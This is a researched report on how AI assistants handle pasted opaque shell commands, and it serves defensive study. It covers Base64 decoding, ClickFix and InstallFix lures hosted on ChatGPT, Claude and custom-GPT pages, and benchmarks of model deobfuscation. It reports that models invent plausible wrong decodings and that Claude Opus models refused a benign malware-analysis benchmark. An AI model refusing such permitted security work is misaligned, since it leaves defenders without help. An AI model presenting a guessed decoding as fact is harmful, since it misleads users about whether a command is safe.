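# What an AI assistant should do when a user pastes an unreadable shell command and asks what it does

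## What is an opaque shell command, and why would someone ask an assistant about it?

A shell command is a line of text that tells a computer's operating system to do something, such as list the files in a folder, install a program, or erase a disk. People type or paste these commands into a program such as Terminal on a Mac or PowerShell on Windows. A command is opaque when the user cannot tell from its text what it does. It may look like a long run of random letters, or it may be a short line that downloads something else and runs it.

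Opaque commands appear in installation guides, forum answers, error messages and chats. Many install ordinary software, but others are part of attacks such as ClickFix, in which a page or message persuades people to paste and run a harmful command. Safe and harmful commands can look much alike, so a person who cannot read one may copy it into an AI assistant and ask what it does.

### What a pasted command can do

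Apple's *What is Terminal on Mac?* describes Terminal as an app for advanced users and developers, though anyone with a Mac can open it. Terminal provides the window, and a separate program called the shell carries out the commands. GNU's *What is a shell?*, from the manual for the Bash shell, defines a shell as both a command interpreter and a programming language. A single pasted line can therefore contain loops, conditions and calls to many other programs. Bash can also run commands that it reads from a file or a string of text, so the instructions that run may differ from the ones on the screen.

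A pasted command runs with the rights of the person who pasted it. Microsoft's *How User Account Control works* explains the Windows version. When a user signs in, Windows creates an access token, a record of what that account may do, and the programs the user starts inherit it. A pasted command can therefore generally read, change or delete whatever the user could. Changing the system itself takes administrator rights, which the user must approve in a prompt. A Mac requires a password at the same point, and macOS has separate privacy permissions for some folders. But a command can reach most of the user's own files without further approval.

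A shell command can access files, the network and devices, and can start and kill other programs (Horowitz and Heer, *ShellVis*, 2026). Many of these effects are hard to reverse. Undoing a wrong command means first finding everything it changed, which may take further complicated commands (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, *NaSh*, 2025). If the command has sent private data to another computer, that can't be undone.

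Opening a web page is less risky than running a shell command. W3C's *Web Platform Design Principles* (2020), guidance from the body that writes the web's standards, asks designers to preserve the expectation that merely visiting a link will not affect the security of the visitor's computer. Browsers enforce this with a sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted code. According to the *Sandbox FAQ* for Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, the processes that draw web pages cannot write to the disk, and a bug in them cannot be used to read arbitrary files. A flaw in the operating system's core can defeat the sandbox, but it still lets people open many unfamiliar links without much harm. A command that a visitor copies from the page into a terminal runs outside the sandbox, with the visitor's own rights. MITRE ATT&CK's *User Execution* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue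 of attack methods, lists bypassing browser sandboxing as one reason attackers want users to paste commands themselves.

Since macOS 26.4, released in March 2026, Terminal can show a warning when someone pastes text into it, saying that scammers often encourage people to do this. MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026) reproduces the warning, which lists "websites, chat agents, apps, files, or a phone call" as the usual channels. According to Apple's *Terminal and script protections*, it appears when the user has not opened Terminal for more than 30 days, the Mac has no common developer tools on it, and the text comes from an app such as a browser, a mail program or a messenger. The warning does not depend on what the pasted text contains, so someone installing a well-known program and someone in the middle of a scam see the same message. Neither learns from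 it what their own command does, which is a good reason to ask an assistant.

### Why the text is unreadable

Some commands are unreadable because they are encoded, which means rewritten in another alphabet by a public rule that anyone can reverse without a key. The usual rule for commands is Base64, which uses 64 printable characters plus an equals sign. Its original purpose was to carry data through systems that accept only plain text, according to the internet standard for it, *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006).

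People often confuse encoding with encryption, which also makes text look like gibberish but requires a secret key to reverse. Base64 is an encoding and has no key. Josefsson writes in the standard that it hides information visually but provides no "computational confidentiality", and mentions users who posted a technical log to get help with some other problem and revealed a password because they didn't know anyone could decode it. Anyone with a decoder can likewise read an encoded command, even though it is unreadable at a glance.

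Obfuscation, which means rewriting code so that it does the same thing but is hard to read, is harder to reverse. *Command-line Obfuscation Detection using Small Language Models* (Outrata, Polak and Kopp, 2024), a study from the network company Cisco, defines command obfuscation as changes to the syntax that don't affect execution. There are endless ways to combine such changes, so no single table undoes them all. Recovering a readable version, called deobfuscation, requires working out how the shell would interpret each piece.

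Other commands are easy to read with a little experience, but they download and run a second set of instructions that the reader doesn't see. Homebrew, a popular tool for installing software on Macs and Linux computers, has such a command on its home page. It uses `curl` to fetch a script from a web address and `bash` to run it. According to *Homebrew/install* (2026), an inventory of that script, the download is 1,167 lines long, and 862 of those lines do the installing. They create a tree of folders, copy Homebrew's code from the hosting site GitHub and, on a Mac without Apple's command-line developer tools, start a further download of about a gigabyte. On macOS the script needs administrator access. The address points to the newest version of the script, so the same command can do something different next month.

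Attackers use the same structure. A short first command often downloads the payload, which is what security researchers call the part of an attack that does the harm. A command can also be opaque for more than one reason. For example, an encoded string may decode to a readable line that only fetches a script the reader has not seen.

### Decoding a harmless example

The command `echo hello` prints the word "hello" and does nothing else. In Base64 it becomes `ZWNobyBoZWxsbw==`.

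A computer stores each character of the command as one byte, which is eight binary digits. Base64 turns three bytes at a time into four characters by splitting their 24 binary digits into four groups of six. Each group is a number from 0 to 63, and the standard assigns a character to each number. Capital letters represent 0 to 25, lowercase letters represent 26 to 51, the digits 0 to 9 represent 52 to 61, and + and / represent 62 and 63.

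| Text | Bytes | The same digits in sixes | As numbers | Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ech` | 01100101 01100011 01101000 | 011001 010110 001101 101000 | 25, 22, 13, 40 | `ZWNo` |
| `o h` | 01101111 00100000 01101000 | 011011 110010 000001 101000 | 27, 50, 1, 40 | `byBo` |
| `ell` | 01100101 01101100 01101100 | 011001 010110 110001 101100 | 25, 22, 49, 44 | `ZWxs` |
| `o` | 01101111 | 011011 110000 | 27, 48 | `bw==` |

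The command has ten characters, counting the space, so the last row has only one. That character's eight digits fill one group of six and part of a second. The encoder adds four zeros to complete the second group, then two equals signs to bring that row's output up to four characters. This is why Base64 strings often end in `=` or `==`.

Decoding runs the table from right to left. Look up each character's number, write the numbers in binary, join the digits, cut them into eights and drop the spare zeros. Out comes `echo hello`. A patient person could do it with a pencil. At no point does anything print "hello", because no shell has received the command; the decoder has only turned one piece of text into another. To run the result, someone must take the further step of handing it to a shell. (Many encoded commands do both in one line, which is why it is safer to decode the string by itself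 than to try the whole line and see.)

PowerShell's option for encoded commands requires text in UTF-16LE, which stores each of these ten characters as two bytes, the second of them zero, so the encoded text becomes `ZQBjAGgAbwAgAGgAZQBsAGwAbwA=`. A decoder that assumes one byte per character will produce the right characters with a zero byte after each.

Decoding a command is a form of static analysis, which means working out what code does without running it. ShellCheck, which searches scripts for dangerous patterns, is a static analysis tool. Dynamic analysis means running the code and observing what it does. The Linux program `try` does this for shell commands. It runs a command against a simulated copy of the file system, reports which files would have changed, and lets the user accept or discard the changes. Reading is enough to understand `echo hello`, but if a command fetches a script,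 reading the command reveals only the script's address. The analyst must then either obtain and read the script or run it somewhere and watch what it does.

### Ordinary reasons for opacity

Homebrew has a practical reason for its one-line installer. The script has to detect the operating system and processor type and set up different folders accordingly, which few users would manage by hand. It also lists what it will do and waits for confirmation, but only after the user has started running it, and other scripts may not pause at all. Homebrew's *Installation* mentions a conventional installer package as an alternative for Macs with Apple's own processors.

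Administrators also encode commands to protect their punctuation. A command often passes through more than one program on its way to PowerShell, and each may interpret quotation marks and braces differently, so a correct command can arrive broken. A Base64 string avoids this problem because it contains no quotation marks or braces. Microsoft's *about PowerShell exe*, the manual page for the program, recommends the encoded form for such commands, and Microsoft's *PowerShell –EncodedCommand and Round-Trips* calls it a way to "wrap" awkward strings. PowerShell sometimes encodes commands automatically. A developer post from Microsoft (2006) shows it encoding a block of code to pass to a second copy of PowerShell. In another post, Microsoft's *use cmd to echo a script block to an encoded command*, the encoded command just prints the opening of a poem repeatedly.

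Opaque commands are often harmless. Splunk's *Detection*, a published rule for spotting encoded PowerShell commands, includes a note that false positives are to be expected from legitimate scripts, administrators and applications. Outrata and colleagues ran an early version of their obfuscation detector on 24 million commands, collected from Windows computers over three days, and sorted the results by hand. Of the flagged commands, 186 were actually obfuscated, including 148 that were benign and 38 that were malicious.

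So four in five of the commands were benign, and opacity alone doesn't prove that a command is malicious. One in five is still a high enough rate to justify a closer look. The figures don't carry over to someone at home, because they come from the logs of universities, companies and hospitals, and cover commands from every origin. A command that a stranger's web page has just told someone to paste may well be more likely to be malicious, but these data don't show how much more likely.

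### What the user may be asking

A user who asks "What does this do?" may want to know what the text means, what will happen if they run it, or whether they should run it.

For `echo hello`, knowing what the text means is nearly enough to know what will happen and whether to run it, since the command just prints a word and is harmless. Homebrew's installer command downloads a script and runs it, so what will happen depends on the script's current contents and on the machine, including which processor it has and whether the developer tools are already installed. Whether to run it depends on facts found in neither the command nor the script, such as whether the user wants Homebrew, whether the computer belongs to an employer, and whether the command came from Homebrew's own site or from a page imitating it. A user on the question-and-answer site Codidact used this command as the example in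 a post titled *Is it a bad idea to pipe a script from curl to your shell?* That user could evidently read the command and was asking whether to run it.

*RACONTEUR* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024), which presents a tool for explaining shell commands, similarly separates what a command does from why it does it. It illustrates the difference with two real commands that share much of their text. Both open a connection to another computer, but one checks whether a server is healthy and the other gives a stranger remote control. The tool explains the command and leaves the reader to judge whether it is malicious. This assumes basic security training, which many people who paste a command into a chat don't have. For them, a correct explanation may not answer the question they care about. Someone who has already run the command also needs to know what to do now.

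An assistant can respond in several ways, and can combine them. It can decode the command and explain the result. It can warn the user, either about this command or about pasting commands from strangers in general. It can withhold assurance, which means explaining what it can see without saying that the command is safe to run. It can refuse to decode or explain the command. Or, if it has the means, it can run the command in a sandbox, here a disposable computer with none of the user's files, and report what happened.

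## How are pasted commands used to attack people?

In a ClickFix attack, the victim runs the harmful command. The attacker only has to write the command, invent a reason to run it, and show both to people, usually on a web page. The reason is often easier to judge than the command, so it helps to know which reasons attackers give and where people see them.

### What the victim sees

A common version begins with a page that imitates a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to tell people from bots. In an example described by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the visitor ticks a box to confirm they are human, and a script on the page copies a PowerShell command to their clipboard. The page then shows instructions for opening the Windows Run dialog, a small box for starting programs, and for pasting and running the clipboard's contents. The visitor hasn't copied anything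 themselves, so they may not realise they are pasting a command. The command downloads a script that installs DeerStealer.

DeerStealer is an infostealer, malware that collects passwords, browser sessions, wallets and files and sends them to an attacker. A browser session keeps someone logged in to a website, so a thief who has it can often enter the account without the password. ClickFix can also deliver other malware. The antivirus company ESET (2025) lists ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, and remote access trojans, which let an attacker control the computer remotely.

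Some pages show an error message instead of a CAPTCHA and offer the command as the fix. Others present it as the normal way to install a program. Attackers can also email an attachment that shows a fake error when the recipient tries to open it.

MITRE ATT&CK added an entry covering all of these attacks in March 2025, called "Malicious Copy and Paste" (T1204.004). It defines the technique as relying on a user "copying and pasting code in order to gain execution", and gives ClickFix as one example. The entry covers Windows, macOS and Linux. The groups it lists include Kimsuky and MuddyWater, which the US government has linked to North Korea and Iran, so both spies and thieves use the technique. The entry also extends slightly beyond shell commands. One listed tool, Kali365, gets victims to copy and paste a login code, which gives the attacker access to an account without running anything on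 the victim's computer.

The Hacker News' *Threat Actors Don't Want Better Attacks. They Want Repeatable Ones* (2026) explains that ClickFix is hard to stop because it involves no attachment for security software to scan and uses no flaw that an update could fix. The article argues that criminal groups prefer methods like this because the same steps work on one company after another. It also cites an analysis by the security company Bitdefender of 700,000 security incidents, in which 84% of the high-severity incidents involved programs already on the machine. An assistant therefore can't recognise an attack by the programs a command uses.

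MITRE advises defenders to look for a sequence of events within a short time. While a browser or mail program is open, a shell starts with suspicious instructions. A new file may then appear in a temporary folder, and the computer connects to an outside address. Security software on the computer can observe each of these events, but an assistant in a chat window receives only the text of the command unless the user explains what led up to it.

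### How common ClickFix is

Most of the published figures come from security companies, and each company counts what its own products or staff see. ESET counts the attacks its software blocked. Microsoft's figure covers cases in which Defender Experts, its team that looks for intrusions at customer organisations, notified a customer. Two articles report that figure, the one on repeatable attacks and The Hacker News' *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (2026). Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) counts ransomware cases. Netskope Threat Labs' *Threat Stats* ranks malware by how many of Netskope's customers it reached.

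| Source | Period | Figure for ClickFix | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESET | December 2024 to May 2025 | Nearly 8% | Attacks that ESET's software blocked |
| Microsoft, in The Hacker News | July 2024 to June 2025 | 47% | Cases in Defender Experts' notifications, by how the attacker first got in |
| Beazley Security | July to September 2026 | Most of the 19% that began with malware | Ransomware cases |
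| Netskope Threat Labs | 28 days to October 19, 2026 | First place | Named malware families, by customers reached |

Microsoft's 47% figure comes from its 2025 *Digital Defense Report*. The Hacker News dates it to 2025, but the report covers July 2024 to June 2025, according to Microsoft (2026).

The gap between 8% and 47% may arise partly because the two figures count different attacks. ESET's total includes everything its software stopped automatically, while Defender Experts deal with attackers who have already got into an organisation or are close to it. If ClickFix is better than other methods at getting past automatic defences, it should make up a larger share of the attacks that Defender Experts handle. But the two companies also have different customers, so the comparison doesn't prove that ClickFix is better at this.

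Articles about ClickFix often repeat that it rose by 517%. The figure comes from ESET's June 2025 threat report (ESET, 2025). It is the increase in detections from the second half of 2024 to the period from December 2024 to May 2025, and it covers everything that ESET classes as ClickFix or FakeCaptcha.

A rise of 517% means slightly more than six times as many detections, from a low starting point. If ESET blocked about as many attacks overall in both periods, ClickFix went from roughly 1.3% of them to 8%. The comparison only runs to May 2025, and it counts attacks that ESET's software blocked, so it is a poor guide to the number of victims.

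More recent sources agree that ClickFix is common. Microsoft's (2026) summary of the report for July 2025 to June 2026 includes it among the methods of deceiving people that "remain effective". *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique* (Palmer, 2026) describes an analysis by the security company ReliaQuest, which found that it had become the leading way of delivering malware. Netskope Threat Labs' *ClickFix* still ranked it first in late October 2026. That ranking needs some caution, because it compares ClickFix, a technique that delivers many kinds of malware, with individual programs. ClickFix was also down 31% on the previous period. A single fall of that size may mean little, but these figures don't show that the rapid growth of early 2025 has continued.

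ClickFix is also not the main route for every kind of crime. Attackers got in by exploiting a service that the victim had exposed to the internet in 28% of Beazley's ransomware cases, compared with 19% of its malware cases of all kinds. The 28% is a share of the cases in which investigators could determine how the attacker got in, and the 19% presumably is too.

Microsoft's, Beazley's and Netskope's figures all describe organisations, so, like Cisco's command logs, they may not carry over to people at home.

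### Lures on AI companies' own websites

Many ClickFix pages are at addresses that resemble a real company's. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign in August 2026 that used many such addresses to spread MacSync and Atomic Stealer (AMOS), two infostealers that target Macs. A careful visitor might notice a misspelled address, but since late 2025 attackers have also placed lures at the real addresses of AI companies, whose products let any user publish a page.

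The first widely reported case involved shared chatbot conversations. IT Brew's *With shared AI chats, malware masquerades as help* covered it in December 2025, and *The AI Attack Surface*, by Huntress, a security company that responds to intrusions, explains how it worked. The attackers had a conversation with ChatGPT or Grok that ended in a harmful "fix" for a common computer problem. They then used the Share button to create a public page on the chatbot's own website and manipulated Google's rankings so that the page appeared near the top of search results.

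A Mac user who searched for ways to clear disk space found two of these conversations among the top results. The instructions looked like plausible advice from a well-known assistant, but the Terminal commands downloaded AMOS. Huntress doesn't say how OpenAI or Grok's developer, xAI, responded.

A suspicious victim of this attack might well have asked ChatGPT about a command that ChatGPT seemed to have recommended. An assistant asked about such a command has no good reason to trust it more because it appeared in a shared ChatGPT conversation. The attacker chose the conversation's contents and published it with the Share button, and nobody checked the advice first.

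Attackers used Claude's sharing feature in much the same way. In a case Huntress investigated, someone searched Google for Claude on the Mac and clicked a sponsored result, which led to a shared conversation on claude.ai. The conversation posed as an Apple Support installation guide and included a command to paste into Terminal. The command started a six-stage process that installed MacSync, which stole browser cookies, passwords, Telegram sessions and the keys developers use to log in to servers and cloud services. There was no misspelled address or browser warning to alert the victim. Huntress's report doesn't include a response from Anthropic.

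In July 2026 attackers turned to Claude Artifacts, small web pages that users can make with Claude and publish. One artifact imitated the download page for Claude's desktop app. People found it through Bing, and it sent them to another website, where they downloaded a remote access trojan called SectopRAT. The attack relied on the same trust in the address, though it involved no pasted command. Huntress counted more than 29 affected organisations.

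Every published artifact has a notice saying its content is "user-generated and unverified", and Huntress writes that Anthropic does no other vetting. Huntress reported the artifact to Anthropic, and it was gone by July 22. The other website stayed up, and Huntress saw more incidents from it through August.

The security company Push Security found a similar use of ChatGPT. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse Shared Content for ChatGPT Phishing Campaign* describes how attackers used ChatGPT's ability to display code as a working page to build imitations of ChatGPT at its real address. These pages led to a fake download page with a malicious program. Push calls such attacks InstallFix, a variant of ClickFix that imitates software installation. It argues that they work because AI tools have made it normal to install software from the command line, even for people who can't tell a legitimate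 command from a harmful one. In August the network company Cato Networks reported an InstallFix campaign in which sponsored Google results led Mac users to a fake download of OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Victims pasted a command into Terminal that installed AMOS.

The campaign reported in September 2026 used a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that any user can set up with their own instructions and publish. *Malicious Custom GPT on chatgpt.com lures users into installing a RAT* (Zorz, 2026) reports that people who searched Google for "chatgpt" saw sponsored links to a custom GPT called "Plus 5.6". When they tried to use it, it showed a notice that the service was unavailable and a link to a "Backup Domain". The link led to a page on Google Sites, Google's free website builder, with a fake CAPTCHA and a command to paste.

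Palmer (2026), in *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT*, reports that the command led to an installer containing a genuine program signed by the camera maker Canon. The attackers had arranged for that program to load their code alongside Canon's. The result was a remote access trojan that could record from the victim's microphone and camera, copy files and install more malware.

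Palmer writes of at least 40 infections in this campaign, but the custom GPT may account for few of them. Zorz writes more precisely that Huntress had responded to at least 40 incidents that came from the Google Sites page, and had confirmed that two of them began with a custom GPT.

OpenAI had removed "Plus 5.6" by September 25, after Huntress reported it. The attackers soon published and advertised a second custom GPT. It was still online when Zorz wrote on September 29, but no longer led to the lure. Huntress says these campaigns often last only hours or days before the provider takes them down, but still attract many people. A user can therefore encounter a malicious page on a well-known company's website before the company knows it exists.

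The standard advice to the public fits some of these cases better than others. Homebrew's home page asks visitors to paste a command into Terminal, so Zorz's statement that no legitimate website will ever ask a visitor to paste something into Terminal or PowerShell is too broad. Huntress' version, which Palmer quotes, is that no legitimate website will ask anyone to paste a command "to prove you're human". That rule is sound, and an assistant that learns that a command came from a CAPTCHA has strong evidence of an attack before decoding anything. An installation guide is much weaker evidence, since real software companies publish them too. An assistant would have to find out whether the guide came from the company that makes the software, and the shared Claude conversation shows that even a correct address can be misleading.

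### The HBO Max advertisements

In September 2026 a Reddit user named Alex Cutts saw an advertisement for an HBO Max app for the Mac. HBO Max doesn't make a Mac app. Attackers had taken over its official account, which Reddit had verified, and used it to run the advertisement. The download button led to instructions for pasting a command into Terminal.

*HBO Max ads on a compromised Reddit account exposed a massive PasteSwitch* (2026), published on the security company Hudson Rock's InfoStealers site, reports that a compromised Reddit account published 108 advertisements in 48 hours. Of these, 46 led to imitations of HBO Max, 47 to pages about AI tools for developers, and 15 to a supposed disk-cleaning guide for Macs. The researchers counted the advertisements from an archive of the account's activity, which doesn't show how many people followed the instructions on those pages.

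They named the wider operation PasteSwitch because every route depended on the victim pasting a command, while the rest could change. The attackers' system checked each visitor before choosing what to send, so two people who followed the same advertisement could get different malware. Mac users could receive MacSync, AMOS or fake versions of cryptocurrency wallet apps. The operation also had Windows malware and programs that steal cryptocurrency by replacing the address a victim is about to send money to.

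A verified account shows only that the platform once confirmed who owned it, not who is using it today or what a command does. The other signs of trust in these campaigns were also limited. Google's sponsored results showed that someone had paid for a position, and Canon's signature covered Canon's program but not the code that the attackers loaded with it. If a user says a command came from HBO Max or ChatGPT, the assistant learns only where the user saw it, which may still help identify the kind of lure.

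Attackers can also rotate the sites that host their lures. The Hacker News' article on 17,000 web addresses, which covers research by the security company CTM360, describes an operation that did this with a small program on the Polygon blockchain. A list of known bad addresses quickly goes out of date against such an operation, so an address missing from the list may just be new.

### What incident reports can't show

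Incident reports are good evidence of how attackers work because researchers can save a malicious page, follow the command through each download and identify the malware at the end. The reports are also consistent. For example, Huntress, Microsoft and InfoStealers all describe pasted commands that install MacSync or AMOS on Macs. An assistant's developer can use the reports to decide which pretexts should prompt a warning.

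Incident reports can't show what share of the commands people bring to assistants is malicious. Microsoft's 47% is the share of certain intrusions that began with ClickFix, not the share of pasted commands that were attacks. The reports leave out people who installed Homebrew without trouble and people who asked an assistant about a suspicious command, got a warning and closed the page.

The people who ask an assistant about a command probably also differ from the people in the reports. Someone who believes a fake CAPTCHA may follow the instructions without looking at the command, so few of those commands may reach an assistant. A user with an installation guide can see the command and has more chance to question it. People who are already suspicious have more reason to ask, which would raise the share of attacks among the commands that assistants see, but developers and students ask about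 harmless commands for their work, which would lower it.

The missing number, the share of pasted commands that are malicious, strongly affects how useful an assistant's warnings would be. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant flags 90% of malicious commands and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 10 of every 1,000 pasted commands are malicious, it will flag 9 of them and about 50 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its warnings will be correct. If 300 of every 1,000 are malicious, the same assistant will flag 270 of them and 35 harmless ones, so about 89% of its warnings will be correct.

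A company that runs an assistant could estimate the share from its own records by having security analysts investigate a random sample of conversations in which users asked about a command. The analysts would need to work quickly, because many of these campaigns disappear within days, and once the download is gone, it may be impossible to tell what a command would have installed. The company could also use its records to measure how often people ask for help with suspicious messages and web pages in general.

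## Can an assistant work out what the command does?

Researchers have measured error rates for many AI models, mostly on whole scripts rather than the single lines people paste into a chat. The better models can usually find what is written in plain text in a script and can often undo one layer of encoding. They do much worse when the text is disguised in several ways at once.

The newest model in these studies is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The leading models of December 2026 are newer and may do better.

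### Decoding by program and by prediction

An assistant can decode a Base64 string in two ways. It can run an ordinary decoding program, which looks up each character in a table and gives the same answer every time, or its language model can write the answer itself. A language model produces text in small pieces, choosing pieces that are likely to come next given everything before them, so its answer is a prediction of the decoded text.

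When a model decodes Base64 itself, the result is often correct. Base64 always turns `ech` at the start of a text into `ZWNo`, and a model can learn such pairs from the many examples in its training data. But a model can also produce a likely answer that is wrong. The string `ZXhhbXBsZS5vcmc=` decodes to `example.org`, but a model whose training data contained far more addresses ending in `.com` might write `example.com`, which looks just as reasonable. A decoding program can't make that mistake, because it converts each character using a fixed table.

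In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026), Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador tested five models, most of them from 2024. They hid an IP address, the number that identifies a computer on a network, in 336 harmless JavaScript programs. They disguised each program in 12 ways and asked the models whether it contained an address and, if so, which one.

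When the address was in Base64, four of the five models always detected that an address was present, and the fifth missed 1%. When the program encrypted the address, all five almost always failed, even though the program contained the key and the decryption steps. Ordinary software could have used that key to recover every address.

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because they measure whether a model detected an address, not whether it copied the address correctly. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reported finding an address about 1,680 times, which matches the number of programs without encryption, but 12.3% of its answers gave the wrong address. It therefore reported a false address in roughly 200 of the programs where it had correctly detected one. One address, 192.168.17.101, accounts for 206 of the wrong answers in the study. It looks familiar because it belongs to a range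 that home and office networks use. Morales and colleagues suggest that models fall back on a plausible default like this when they can't decode the real text.

Real malware is harder. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (Kim, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 634 malicious scripts. The models had to find the web addresses, site names, IP addresses and files in the scripts without running anything. Two security experts produced the answer key by analysing the scripts by hand. The table shows the share of items that three of the models found.

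| How the script contains the item | Items | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In plain view | 858 | 91.7% | 89.4% | 66.9% |
| In pieces or out of order, one step to undo | 230 | 90.9% | 88.3% | 27.8% |
| Encoded, one step to undo | 85 | 82.4% | 80.0% | 16.5% |
| Two steps to undo | 156 | 69.9% | 69.2% | 2.6% |
| Three or more steps to undo | 21 | 19.0% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
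| Assembled by the script's own logic | 1,230 | 35.4% | 46.1% | 1.5% |

The third row is the closest to a command with one Base64 string in it. GPT-5.6 Terra missed about one in six of those items, and a decoding program would have recovered them all. The last row covers nearly half of the items, and there even the best model found fewer than half. Such items have no standard encoding to reverse. A model has to follow the script's instructions one after another and keep track of each intermediate value, and Kim and colleagues found that items built up in a loop were the hardest. (They also tried Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which refused the task.)

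Models also reported items that weren't there. About 31% of what GPT-5.6 Terra reported didn't match the answer key. Many of the leading models' errors were nearly correct, such as an address with a few characters missing. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, often reported example addresses copied from the researchers' instructions.

A decoding program should help a model, but the model has to use it well. Kim and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a set of simple tools for decoding and joining text. The model then invented far fewer items, and the share of plainly visible items it found rose from 67% to 73%. But it found slightly fewer of the encoded ones, partly because the longer exchanges more often ended without a usable answer. This was one small model with no training in using the tools, so a leading model might do much better. The result still suggests that an assistant's developer shouldn't leave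 all the decoding to the model. The developer's software could find and decode a plain Base64 string before the model starts writing.

The model is still useful for recognising how a script is disguised. Ordinary programs that search for text that looks like an address found only about a fifth of the items in Kim and colleagues' scripts. It makes sense for the model to identify the encoding and for a program to reverse it.

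### Why a plausible wrong decoding is worse than none

In *Assessing LLMs in Malicious Code Deobfuscation of Real-world Malware Campaigns*, Patsakis, Casino and Lykousas (2024) tested four models on 2,000 PowerShell scripts from Emotet, a malware operation that spread through Office documents attached to emails. Each script contained a list of web addresses for downloading the malware. The attackers hid the addresses by cutting them into short pieces, swapping some characters and surrounding them with meaningless code.

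The researchers gave the models a lot of help by removing the outer layer of Base64 with ordinary software, telling them to look for web addresses, and describing how to put the pieces back together. They counted an address as correct only if it matched the real one, and separately counted how often the model got the domain (the site's name) right.

| Model | Full addresses correct | Domains correct | Invented domains |
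|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.6% | 88.8% | 1,013 |
| Gemini Pro | 36.8% | 54.1% | 4,024 |
| Code Llama | 22.1% | 35.6% | 5,656 |
| Mixtral | 11.6% | 30.3% | 9,415 |

Most of the invented domains were incorrect versions of real ones. For example, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro both left the last three letters of an online shop's name out of its domain. A reader would see an ordinary web address with nothing to suggest an error.

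If an assistant tells a user that it couldn't decode a command, the user still has a good reason not to run it, but a wrong decoding takes that reason away. Suppose the user or the assistant looks up the decoded address to see whether anyone has reported it as malicious. If the assistant got a few letters of the address wrong, the search will be for a different site, or one that doesn't exist, and will probably find nothing bad. The user may then run the command with more confidence than before.

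Wrong decodings can also hurt people who have nothing to do with the command. Patsakis and colleagues point out that an invented domain may well be a real, harmless site that was common in the model's training data. A security team that automatically blocked every domain a model reported could block that site while leaving the attacker's reachable. Patsakis and colleagues also warn that a model which invents domains may invent behaviour when it doesn't understand part of a script. They conclude that a model should report that it can't do the task instead of returning a wrong result.

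An assistant that has only predicted a decoding can follow this advice by telling the user so. Anyone with an encoding program can test the prediction by encoding it and comparing the result with the original string. In the example above, `example.com` encodes to `ZXhhbXBsZS5jb20=`, which differs from the original, so the decoding must be wrong.

### Rewriting obfuscated code

Models and ordinary programs are more closely matched on obfuscated code. Rule-based deobfuscators recognise common tricks and undo them. A model can also explain the result in plain language, but *Deconstructing Obfuscation* (2025), a study of low-level machine instructions, warns that models may describe "hallucinated" logic, meaning steps that the code doesn't contain.

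*JSDEOBSBENCH* (Chen, Jin and Lin, 2025) measured how often a model's cleaned-up version of a disguised program still works. The researchers took 1,298 JavaScript solutions to programming exercises and disguised them with combinations of seven common methods, producing 36,260 programs. Each exercise comes with inputs and correct outputs, so they could run the model's version and check its answers. For another 4,515 disguised programs, all malicious, they compared recorded behaviour instead.

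Of GPT-4o's versions that passed a basic check for valid JavaScript, 93.4% gave the right outputs. The average for the six models was about 63%, and the lowest was 30%. Two popular deobfuscators, JS-deobfuscator and Synchrony, reached about 84% each. GPT-4o's versions were also simpler and closer to the original code than the tools' versions. So for obfuscated code, unlike for Base64, the best model beat the usual tools, but most of the other models did worse than the tools.

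GPT-4o still changed what the program did in about 7% of cases, and its version would usually have looked cleaner than the original. Chen and colleagues could catch these errors because they knew the correct outputs, but someone who pastes a command from a web page has no correct output to compare against. An assistant that shows a tidied version of a command should therefore present it as an aid to reading that may not do the same thing as the original.

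### Explaining a command

A model can decode every character of a command correctly and still leave out what the user most needs to know. Deng and colleagues made an early attempt to measure this when they tested Raconteur, the command explainer that separates what a command does from its purpose. They presented it at the NDSS security conference in 2025 and compared it with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

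Raconteur has three modules. The behaviour explainer describes each part of the command and summarises the whole. It is a small open model, ChatGLM2-6B, which the researchers trained further on commands paired with explanations. The intent identifier compares that summary with the descriptions of attack methods in MITRE ATT&CK and picks the closest match. The third module searches manuals for relevant passages and adds them to the question, so Raconteur can explain commands that exist only inside one company.

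To test whether the explanations would help someone recognise an attack, Deng and colleagues had a second model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, use them to classify each command as malicious or benign. It caught 59.8% of the malicious commands with GPT-4's explanations and 79.2% with Raconteur's. The published figures imply that about half of the commands were malicious and that the false alarm rates were roughly 18% for GPT-4 and 16% for Raconteur, so Raconteur's explanations didn't do better just by making every command sound dangerous.

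The test measures how well an explanation conveys that a command is malicious, but doesn't directly measure whether the explanation is correct. GPT-4 could have described every part of a command accurately and still contributed to a missed attack if it described a connection to an attacker's computer in neutral terms. The test also doesn't show that GPT-4 would have missed 40% of the attacks if someone had asked it directly whether each command was malicious. The researchers had trained Raconteur to point out malicious intent, but they may not have instructed GPT-4 to do so.

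The choice of judge could also have favoured Raconteur. The researchers trained Raconteur on model answers written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was also the judge, so the explanations it judged were in a style much like its own. People might draw different conclusions from the same text, and Deng and colleagues studied this separately with students.

Despite these limits, the test supports having an assistant mention any sign of malicious purpose it has noticed, even when the user asks only what a command does, because an accurate description may not be enough. Purpose is harder to identify than behaviour, though. Raconteur's best version named the right attack method on its first try 52.4% of the time, compared with 26.0% for GPT-4. Deng and colleagues also saw Raconteur explain commands hidden in Base64, but they had no collection of obfuscated commands to test this properly.

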